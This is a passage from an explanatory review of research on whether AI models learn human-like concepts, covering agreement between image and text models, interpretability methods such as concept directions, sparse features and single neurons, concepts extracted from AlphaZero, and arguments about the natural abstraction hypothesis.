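Gideoni and colleagues argue that image models and text models will never fully agree, because images and text contain different information. For example, DINOv3 gives two street scenes from COCO a cosine similarity of 0.96, but a text model gives their captions a similarity of only 0.44. One scene's captions describe red double-decker buses in a British city, and the other's describe an old building with a spire at night. Conversely, two captions about a small bird on a branch have a similarity of 0.97, but their photographs have a similarity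 of −0.06. The image and text similarities differ by more than 0.4 for about 2% of COCO pairs.

To measure the typical mismatch between two models, Gideoni and colleagues calculated how similar many pairs of items were in each model, squared the differences between the models, averaged the squares and took the square root. The table gives the results relative to the mismatch between a pair of text models, which was 0.05.

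| Models compared | Relative mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image network and its text network | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image network | 10.9 |

The mismatch between image models and language models is about three times the mismatch within either kind. But the last row also shows a large mismatch between CLIP and DINOv3, which both process pictures, so the measure must pick up more than the difference between pictures and text. CLIP's image similarities probably fall in a narrower range than DINOv3's, which would produce a large mismatch even if the two networks ranked the pairs alike. The comparisons within each kind also use closely related models, such as two sizes of DINOv3, which makes the threefold difference look larger than it might otherwise be.

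### When a linear map can connect two models

Many vision-language models join an image network to a language model with a linear map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Gideoni and colleagues prove when such a map can send every concept in one model exactly to its counterpart in the other. Any relation of adding and scaling among the concepts in the first model must also hold in the second. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the image model, the same must be true in the language model.

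Two models can share some analogies even when no linear map leads from one to the other. Suppose one model represents concepts A, B, C and D by the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other by (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In both, the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. But D is four times A only in the first model, so no linear map leads from the first to the second. A linear map from the second to the first only has to drop the extra number, which might record something like the lighting in a photograph. Captions lose information in the same way. If someone describes a plain green picture as "green", no later step can recover the exact shade.

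To test analogies in real models, Gideoni and colleagues took a standard set written for text, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", and collected five to ten photographs for each concept. They kept 15,455 analogies covering 746 concepts. A model passed this example if the UK was among the ten concepts nearest to France − Paris + London. Every text model passed more than 75% of the analogies, and every image model passed fewer than 45%.

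The result partly reflects the choice of analogies. Countries and cities are harder to photograph than to name, and an average of a few photographs of France might combine a tower, a field and food. Analogies based on visual relations, such as the same object in daylight and at dusk, might favour the image models. The proof also concerns exact relations, while real embeddings satisfy analogies only roughly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a linear map would be inaccurate than that no linear map would be useful.

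Gideoni and colleagues trained a vision-language model without any captioned examples of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. Its image network and language model had each already learned these concepts separately. The combined model recognised them in 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% when training included the captioned examples. If the two networks had shared one similarity structure, learning to match the other concepts across the networks should have been enough to match these too.

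They also trained 37 vision-language models that differed only in the image network. Models whose image network agreed more with the language model made fewer of the typical mistakes, such as miscounting the legs of altered animals. Agreement made almost no difference on tests of reasoning. They have not yet shown that raising agreement would remove the mistakes.

### Stronger and weaker tests

Shi and colleagues explain why studies of the same models reach opposite conclusions. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second, and a pair can pass the weaker test but fail the stronger one. Suppose the beach, the ship and the orange lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the sunset in one model, and at 1, 4 and 9 in another. The models pass any test that compares only the order of the neighbours, but fail one that compares the distances.

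The full Platonic claim requires agreement on all distances, but the main evidence for it came from neighbour overlap, a much weaker test. Gideoni and colleagues, who used raw similarities, and You and colleagues, who used small values of τ, tested something nearer to the full claim. Enlarging the collection also makes the test finer, because the nearest ten of 15 million items are far closer to the query than the nearest ten of 1,024. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in overlap to this. Murphy and Brostow's rotations concern words and classes rather than individual photographs, so they can fit fairly well even if the models rank different pairs of car photographs as most alike.

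Image and language models therefore group things in broadly similar ways, with sea scenes near other sea scenes and fruit near other fruit. They share less of the finer ordering and little of the exact distances between things. Gideoni and colleagues accept that weaker versions of the hypothesis, which claim only partial agreement, probably hold.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models would agree up to a rotation under certain conditions. These require pictures and text to show the same world, and training pairs to relate the same states of that world. Real captions do not meet this standard. Huh and colleagues themselves noted that different senses may capture different information, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

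Picture archives had long dealt with the same problem. The record for the wolf in Yosemite gave a time that the photograph did not show, and no ordinary record would describe the pattern of the wolf's fur. On ILIAS, too, photographs and written descriptions complemented each other. But missing information does not fully explain the gap between pictures and text. Their agreement stopped rising once captions reached a few hundred words, even though captions of that length gave the language model far more detail than normal ones.

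The theoretical paper also suggests that scale is not the only way to increase agreement. A text model trained on the text that accompanies 940 million web pictures scored 0.184 for agreement with image models, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is several hundred times larger, scored 0.154. This is presumably because text written to go with pictures contains more information about what things look like.

### Agreement between models and agreement with people

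None of these experiments collected human judgments. Two image models that both placed lizards near fruit because of similar textures would score well on neighbour overlap, even though most people would disagree with that grouping. Such shared errors are plausible, since Ilyas and colleagues showed that two networks can rely on the same faint patterns that people overlook.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a related argument from the philosophy of mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a mental state that occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in bad light. Its occurrence alone does not show whether it means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog, or horse in bad light" and is always right. Measures of agreement between models have the same limitation, because two models may respond alike to every picture in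 a collection without responding to what people mean by a word. Landau and Keren think that what a state means depends on what the rest of the system does with it, so determining its meaning requires looking at how the model works inside.

Ramidi and Scharp add that all the available data come from human life on Earth. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so part of the shared structure could come from these common sources. That would make some resemblance to human categories unsurprising, but it would weaken the case for natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that even a very different learner would be expected to reach.

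## Looking for human concepts inside models

Landau and Keren recommend looking inside a model to find out what it represents. Researchers who do this usually start from a named concept, such as stripes, and search the network for something that corresponds to it.

### Units and the pictures that excite them

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. The oldest method of looking for human concepts in these units is to run thousands of pictures through the network and look at the ones that give a unit its highest values. If they all show wheels, the unit may detect wheels.

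In 2017 David Bau and colleagues automated this with Network Dissection. The program compared the places where each unit was active with outlines people had drawn around labelled concepts, then ranked networks by how many units matched a concept closely enough (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*). Units that detected something outside the list of concepts did not count towards a network's ranking.

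Some units don't match any single human concept. Anthropic (2023) describes the best-known example, a unit in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

People can score above chance on tests of whether they understand a unit even when they have seen almost nothing about what excites it. In one common design, people see the pictures that excite a unit most and least, then choose which of two new pictures also excites it. Colin and colleagues replaced the most exciting pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B/32, because they could still rule out an answer by working out what the unit did not respond to. Earlier researchers had rated ResNet-50 easier to understand than ViT-B/32, by 83%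 to 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when the scores are measured from these new baselines.

### A direction for stripes

A concept need not have a unit of its own. It may correspond to a direction, a particular mixture of many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described a way to find such a direction and test whether it affects the network's answers. For stripes and zebras, the method works like this:

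1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to draw a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the direction for stripes.
4. Take a photograph of a zebra and calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".
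5. Repeat step 4 for many zebra photographs. The result is the share of them for which the score would rise.

Suppose the layer has only two units. The striped pictures cluster around (5, 4) and the random ones around (1, 1), with the same round spread. The boundary then lies at right angles to the difference, (4, 3), which gives a direction of (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. For one zebra photograph, the "zebra" score rises at a rate of 2 as the first unit increases and falls at a rate of 1 as the second does. Its sensitivity to stripes is

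0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.0

For another photograph, the rates are 0.5 and −1, and the sensitivity is −0.2. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the final result is 0.9. This result depends only on the signs, so a strong positive effect counts the same as a tiny one.

The classifier will draw a boundary between any two sets of pictures, so even a randomly chosen set yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

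The first three steps show only that the layer contains information about stripes, which the network might never use. For example, a layer could record whether a photograph was taken indoors without this affecting the label. Steps 4 and 5 connect the direction to the answer, and many studies of concepts inside networks stop before them.

To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with words written on them. Some networks saw mostly correct words and others saw mostly random ones. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without words to see whether each had relied on the image or the words, and the method's results closely matched what these tests showed. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from heat maps of important pixels and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

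The method also found differences between networks' concepts and human ones. In a network that grades an eye disease, a sign of more advanced disease raised the score for the mildest grade, and the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. This finding is more useful than a list of errors because it suggests why the errors occur.

A direction can also represent less than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues made one from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes. The direction evidently reflected the suits, which distinguish chief executives from random pictures but have little to do with running a company.

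### Sparse features

Both methods above test one concept at a time. Researchers who wanted to list everything a layer represents first had to explain units like the one that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It learns a large set of them and rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

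x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each f is how much of that direction is present. Training forces nearly all the amounts to be zero. In the layer with two units, suppose the learned directions include stripes at (0.8, 0.6), fur at (−0.6, 0.8) and wheels at (0, −1). The activations (1.6, 1.2) are then twice the stripes direction, so a single feature describes them even though both units are active. After training, a person names each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it.

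In 2023, Anthropic trained a second network to extract features from a small language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features from its middle layer. Researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance, which removes one source of bias. But the second network only approximates the model, and the features depend partly on how researchers trained that network.

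### A second look at single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description of its workings as sparse autoencoders do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026). He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used older models and weaker tools.

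Cammarata also revisited Inception v1, the model with the cat-and-car unit. He blames its confusing final layer mainly on flaws in the network's design. After he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the units in that layer. Smaller versions had broader units, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

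The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". He counts this as one job that grew, but a person shown only the first and last examples would see no connection.

His colleagues tested neurons in another Qwen model more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a vague description such as "American places" would often pass. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

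In November, Anthropic published a related result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words using a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

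Their first example shows why a neuron with a single function need not correspond to a single human concept. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is easy to name, but it groups the two because of how their names are spelled.

Even if most neurons are easy to name, there may be too many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token, or piece of text, rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its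 long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts.

### How well people understand six image models

Most of this neuron research concerns language models. For image models, the best comparison is a May 2026 study in which Colin and colleagues tested whether people can understand the features of six models. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The researchers extracted sparse features from each model and tested the ones that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet pictures. They recruited about 440 people and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

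Participants saw nine pictures that strongly excited a feature, heat maps of where it was active in them, and an artificial picture made to excite it. Some then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. A click at an average level of activity scores 0.5, and one at the strongest point scores 1. For clicks above the average,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

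where p is the share of the picture less active than the clicked point and m is the share below the average. If m is 0.80 and p is 0.95, the score is 0.875.

Other participants described the feature in their own words. The researchers used CLIP's similarity scores to measure how well each description fitted the pictures. They also measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

| Model | Clicking, out of 100 | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
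|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

ViT-B beat all four newer models of similar size on every measure. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, though these were among the features they understood worst. The test may favour ViT-B because it was based on features that matter for naming ImageNet classes, and training on labels prepares a network for that task.

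Colin and colleagues then asked which properties of a model correlated with how understandable it was. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings of the six models are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Property of the model | Clicking | Fit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet classes | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling every pixel | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
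| Accuracy at grouping the parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Match with people's fine similarity judgements (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Match with people's broad similarity judgements (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match with people's broad similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| How concentrated the features are in one place | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Only the last two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that understandability is independent of performance and is associated with human-like broad categories. The data support the second claim better than the first. With six models, a correlation has to be very strong to reach significance, and the correlations in the first two rows are all negative, so the data do not rule out some trade-off between performance and understandability. The THINGS result is one of more than two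 dozen correlations, but it has the same sign on all three measures.

If similarity to people's broad judgements makes features easier to understand, training a model on people's odd-one-out choices should make its features clearer. Colin and colleagues call this a promising direction but have not tried it.

### Turning a word into a picture

Researchers can make a picture that activates a feature instead of searching a collection for one. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues did this in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (January 2026) to test whether Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model, represents a word and a picture of the same thing similarly.

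They took the model's activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words to isolate what was specific to that word. They then changed a plain grey picture over 600 steps until its activations at that layer pointed as closely as possible in the same direction as the word's. Unrestricted changes tend to produce patterns that exploit quirks of one network and that other networks don't recognise. To discourage this, they built the picture from coarse and fine layers together and kept shifting it and adding noise. They asked a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5, what the picture showed.

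They tested more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the pictures of animals, 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations. Other researchers had found such agreement only from the middle layers onwards.

These figures come from prompts that named the category, such as asking which animal the picture showed. Without that hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. The hint matters most for seasons, since a random guess among four would be right a quarter of the time. Some pictures contained the concept's name, or words describing it, instead of the thing itself. GPT-5 may have just read the words, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count these pictures. A person would not recognise many of the pictures.

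By the time a picture reaches the language model's first layer, a complete image network has processed it. The finding is that the image network's output already matches the language model's early representations of some words.

Famous people and nationalities failed at every layer, and nearly all categories failed at layers 15 and 20. These failures do not prove that the word and the picture have different representations, because the search may have missed a suitable picture. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their results as a minimum. In a second model, InternVL 3 8B, animals remained recognisable in the middle layers, so the drop in those layers may be specific to Gemma.

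### Finding what one looks for

One weakness of these methods is that researchers who search with human labels tend to find human labels. Network Dissection could only match units to concepts on its list, and Wybitul and colleagues started from English words, so neither method would detect a layer separating pictures in a way that no word describes. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list, but people still have to name the features, and they are likely to name the part of a feature that they recognise. Another weakness is that different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions about which concepts a network has, according to work cited in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

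Finding "stripes" inside a network is evidence that it represents something close to stripes, but poor evidence that human concepts make up most of what it represents. To estimate how much of what a network represents falls outside human concepts, researchers need a way to find concepts that nobody has named.

### Concepts from a chess program

Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Earlier researchers had found human chess concepts in its network, which is striking given how it learned, although they had been looking for those concepts.

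AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and looked for a direction v that is more strongly present in the preferred one:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the list of activations at a given step of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ is the list at the same step of a rejected one. Keeping the sum small sets most entries of v to zero, so the direction contains little that is irrelevant. The calculation uses no human labels.

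They then discarded most of the candidates. First they used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since a simple idea would have been settled earlier. Next they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version that rarely chose the right moves for it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games did not account for the concept consistently better than human games did. "New" in this study therefore means rare in a sample of human games, not necessarily unknown to every human player.

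In the final test, four of the world's strongest grandmasters solved puzzles that illustrated a few concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues did include such a comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's own examples than from random positions. The study provides good evidence that the program's concepts can be taught to another program and suggestive evidence that they can be taught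 to people.

The concepts were partly familiar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, a familiar idea, but does so to make a later queen sacrifice work. In another, a player advances the pawns in front of their own king, against the usual advice to keep the king safe. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn rules about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero weighs concepts without those rules. On this account, many of the program's ideas combine human concepts in ways that people would not consider.

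### New words

Schut and colleagues point out that explaining a machine's concepts may require new language. They avoided the problem by showing examples to experts who could see the pattern for themselves. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining new words for what models represent. Kim had also worked on the stripes method and the chess study.

The "John" neuron shows why a new word might help. Calling it a neuron for a person's name would mislead, and "things whose next word is John" is awkward and may still be slightly wrong. A new word, taught through examples, would not bring the associations of an old one. But it would be useful only if people who learned it from the same examples applied it to new cases in the same way as each other and the model. The grandmasters took a small version of that test, without a new word. On one concept, a player who had missed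 all four puzzles beforehand found AlphaZero's move in two of the four new ones. On another, a player who had found AlphaZero's move in a first puzzle chose differently in a later one because the player, unlike AlphaZero, did not value space on the board over the lost pawn.

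## Arguments about whether an AI would use human concepts

When a grandmaster and AlphaZero value a position differently, the grandmaster gets a puzzle wrong. A mismatch between human and AI concepts can do much more harm when an AI acts on someone's behalf, because it carries out instructions using its own concepts. Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human abilities) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs something in its model of the world that counts as a paperclip, and it will make more of whatever that concept covers.

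In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) cite an accident in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. They blame software that had no concept of a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A rule about giving way to pedestrians does not protect someone the software fails to recognise as a pedestrian.

### Search requests and instructions

Colour histograms had a similar weakness. When the user supplied a picture of a sunset, the system's similarity measure ranked an orange as the best match. A search request is roughly like an instruction to an AI, because in both cases a person briefly indicates what they want and the machine's way of grouping things determines the rest. The comparison holds only in part, and it is an inference from the search experiments, none of which involved an AI acting on instructions.

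A searcher sees the orange at once and can reject it, which is how relevance feedback worked. Someone who gives an instruction may never see the mistake. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to delete the duplicates among his photographs of the family dog. The assistant treats two pictures taken a second apart as duplicates and deletes the only one in which the dog's eyes are open. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because the deleted picture is no longer there. A bad search, by contrast, leaves the collection unchanged, so the user can try again.

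In another respect the comparison is unfair to AI, because a current assistant can ask what "duplicate" means or follow a paragraph of explanation, and a histogram could do neither. But an assistant is most likely to ask when a case seems doubtful, and an assistant with the wrong concept might not find this case doubtful.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Such mismatches would be rarer if the world itself pushed every capable learner towards the same concepts. The researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims:

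- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to things far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a box of bouncing balls, small uncertainties about positions and speeds grow until nobody can say where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box don't change, so a summary needs only those.

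Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and convergence as partly a matter for mathematical proof. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the abstractions in any environment. People could then use it on the real world and check whether it found things like trees and cars.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For instance, many AIs might converge on good summaries that people don't use. The comparisons between image models and language models are evidence only about convergence, and they found it mainly in broad groupings. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique of the project, gave formal proofs of several of the project's results but questioned its progress and its usefulness for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Wentworth had assumed from examples in physics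 that the summaries are short, but he has since accepted that his mathematics does not show this.

John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the "unique" version, people and AIs converge on a single set of natural abstractions. In the "useful" version, there is a limited number of good abstractions, and different learners may pick different ones. Grouping whales with fish predicts their shape and where they live, while grouping them with mammals predicts how they breathe and feed their young. An AI counting the fish in a bay could reasonably use either grouping. If only the useful version is true, people still have to find out which concept an AI has picked, but they have fewer possibilities to check.

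### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure that another has a counterpart of its concept. They treat a concept as a latent, a quantity in a learner's model that can't be observed directly but explains what the learner does observe. A coin's bias is an example, since people see only the tosses.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both learners can observe. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

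mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both 0, or close to it

Mediation means that once Λ is known, seeing one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part is enough to work out Λ. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about Λ after seeing one part. It is measured in bits, so two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit.

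Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both biases are equally likely. Two people each toss it many times. The chance that any one toss is heads is 50%. But the chance that both sets of tosses begin with heads is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.34, more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because heads in one set makes the 80% bias more likely and so makes heads more likely in the other. For someone who already knows that the bias is 80%, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and seeing one set doesn't change what they expect from the other. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition.

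Redundancy depends on the number of tosses, and either set will reveal the bias if it is long enough. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% bias by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After a single head the odds are 4 to 1, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. After seven heads and three tails the odds are 256 to 1 (4⁴), which leaves about 0.04 bits.

A real coin can have any bias. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the share of heads in 500 tosses will typically be within about two percentage points of that, so either of two such sets reveals the approximate bias but not the exact one. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar argument about two sets of 500 rolls of a die. Other summaries of a coin meet only one of the conditions.

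| Summary | Does it explain the whole connection between the sets? | Does either set reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The approximate bias | Nearly | Nearly always |
| Whether the coin favours heads or tails | No, since the bias could still be 51% or 99% | Nearly always |
| The bias and the year on the coin | Yes | No, since tosses say nothing about the year |
| A full record of the first set | Yes | No, only the first set does |

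The guarantee concerns two learners, Alice and Bob. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it can be calculated from any latent Bob uses that explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Each set of tosses reveals the bias, so the two sets have the bias in common. Bob's latent has to account for everything they have in common, so it must contain the bias. If Bob's latent consists of the bias and the year, for example, leaving out the year gives Alice's concept.

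The guarantee also requires redundancy, meaning that each set alone must be enough to reveal Alice's concept. This is because Bob is free to use the full record of either set as his latent, and her concept has to be calculable from whichever one he uses.

The result degrades gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, all biases of the coin are equally likely and each set has 1,000 tosses. Someone who sees only the second set has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first. By their theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

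These results assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of outcomes, that they divide the world into the same two parts, and that each of their latents explains the whole connection between those parts. Many pairs of things have no natural latent, because nothing that can be learned from each one separately accounts for everything they share.

Let X₁ be the front half of a dog and X₂ the back half. Either half usually shows that the animal is a dog, so the concept "dog" meets the redundancy condition. But it fails mediation, because even among dogs, a spotted front makes a spotted back more likely. Bob's full explanation of how the halves match would still determine whether the animal is a dog, along with whether it is spotted and many other things. His model would therefore contain the information that an animal is a dog but might not use it to group animals.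 Similarly, before AligNet training, the embeddings of CapPa and SigLIP could separate animals from vehicles but gave other differences more weight.

### Reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts

Del Rivo argues that the world may allow many ways of sorting things, and that human needs and brains may have determined which of them entered our languages. Rane and colleagues describe a related argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In it, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does would fit all three.

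Wentworth and Lorell counter that babies learn words from a handful of examples. If a word had a million possible meanings and each example ruled out half of those remaining, a baby would need about 20 examples. A baby who needs only three must start with about eight candidates, so something must narrow the list beforehand. That could be the structure of the world, or the structure of the human brain, which the baby shares with the adult speaker but not with an AI. Babies' fast word learning is therefore good evidence that people converge on concepts, but much weaker evidence that an AI would.

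More useful concepts might also be unfamiliar. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since ancient Greece, while people's concept of a dog has hardly changed. Del Rivo expects a similar split in AI. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so even a very capable AI might keep them. In physics and mathematics, such an AI would probably invent new concepts. These take computing effort to use, which is why nobody would aim a cannon with quantum mechanics, but that matters less as systems grow more powerful.

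Some categories exist only because of a purpose. Nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without a game to play, and Del Rivo expects AIs to create many such categories for their own tasks. "Lamp" is partly such a category, and a machine may not need light. But an AI that has to predict what people do must learn their purposes too. It will need the category "lamp" because people buy lamps, switch them on and search for pictures of them.

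Cultures differ in their concepts too. Polynesian sailors navigated in ways that modern sailors would find hard to follow, even though human brains are far more like one another than like an AI. One reply is that the sailors chose from a limited set of concepts that the sea and the sky made useful. This gives up the unique version of the hypothesis but keeps the useful version. Wentworth adds that people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but will recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it. He thinks the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but he is less confident that human values themselves are, mainly because cultures disagree about them.

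The networks that called a cat with elephant skin an elephant also seem to count against the hypothesis. Its defenders reply that those networks learned from still photographs, while people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes in which shape is more useful. They also suspect that weak models form confused concepts that stronger ones replace, which fits with later models relying more on shape. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has drawn a chart of how a model's concepts might become clearer as it approaches human ability, then harder for people to follow as it surpasses it. If that is right, agreement between people and today's models is weak evidence that far more capable models would also agree with people.

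Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, accepts the mathematics of natural latents but doubts that it describes how the world is divided. Wentworth's standard example is the temperature of a gas, which can be estimated from any sizeable chunk and accounts for what distant chunks have in common. Stakenborg objects that an observer has to decide how to divide the gas and which details to ignore, and that physics does not determine those choices. This counts against the claim that natural abstractions are independent of the observer. It is a weaker objection to temperature itself, because people who divide the gas into larger or smaller chunks will find the same temperature in each one unless the chunks are tiny.

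Stakenborg's argument about data is stronger. It resembles Ramidi and Scharp's point about who took the photographs and wrote the captions, but goes further. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and adding satellite images and medical scans would not make the data neutral, because people also chose what those instruments measure. A model trained only on simulations of quantum physics might learn concepts very different from human ones. On this view, AI has human-like concepts because of how companies currently train it, and a change in training could remove them.

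### Agreement that breaks under pressure

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more modest account, using an analogy with evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast. That body shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same seas without one and look quite different. Likewise, learners may reach the same concepts when they have similar data, goals and designs, and different concepts when one of these differs.

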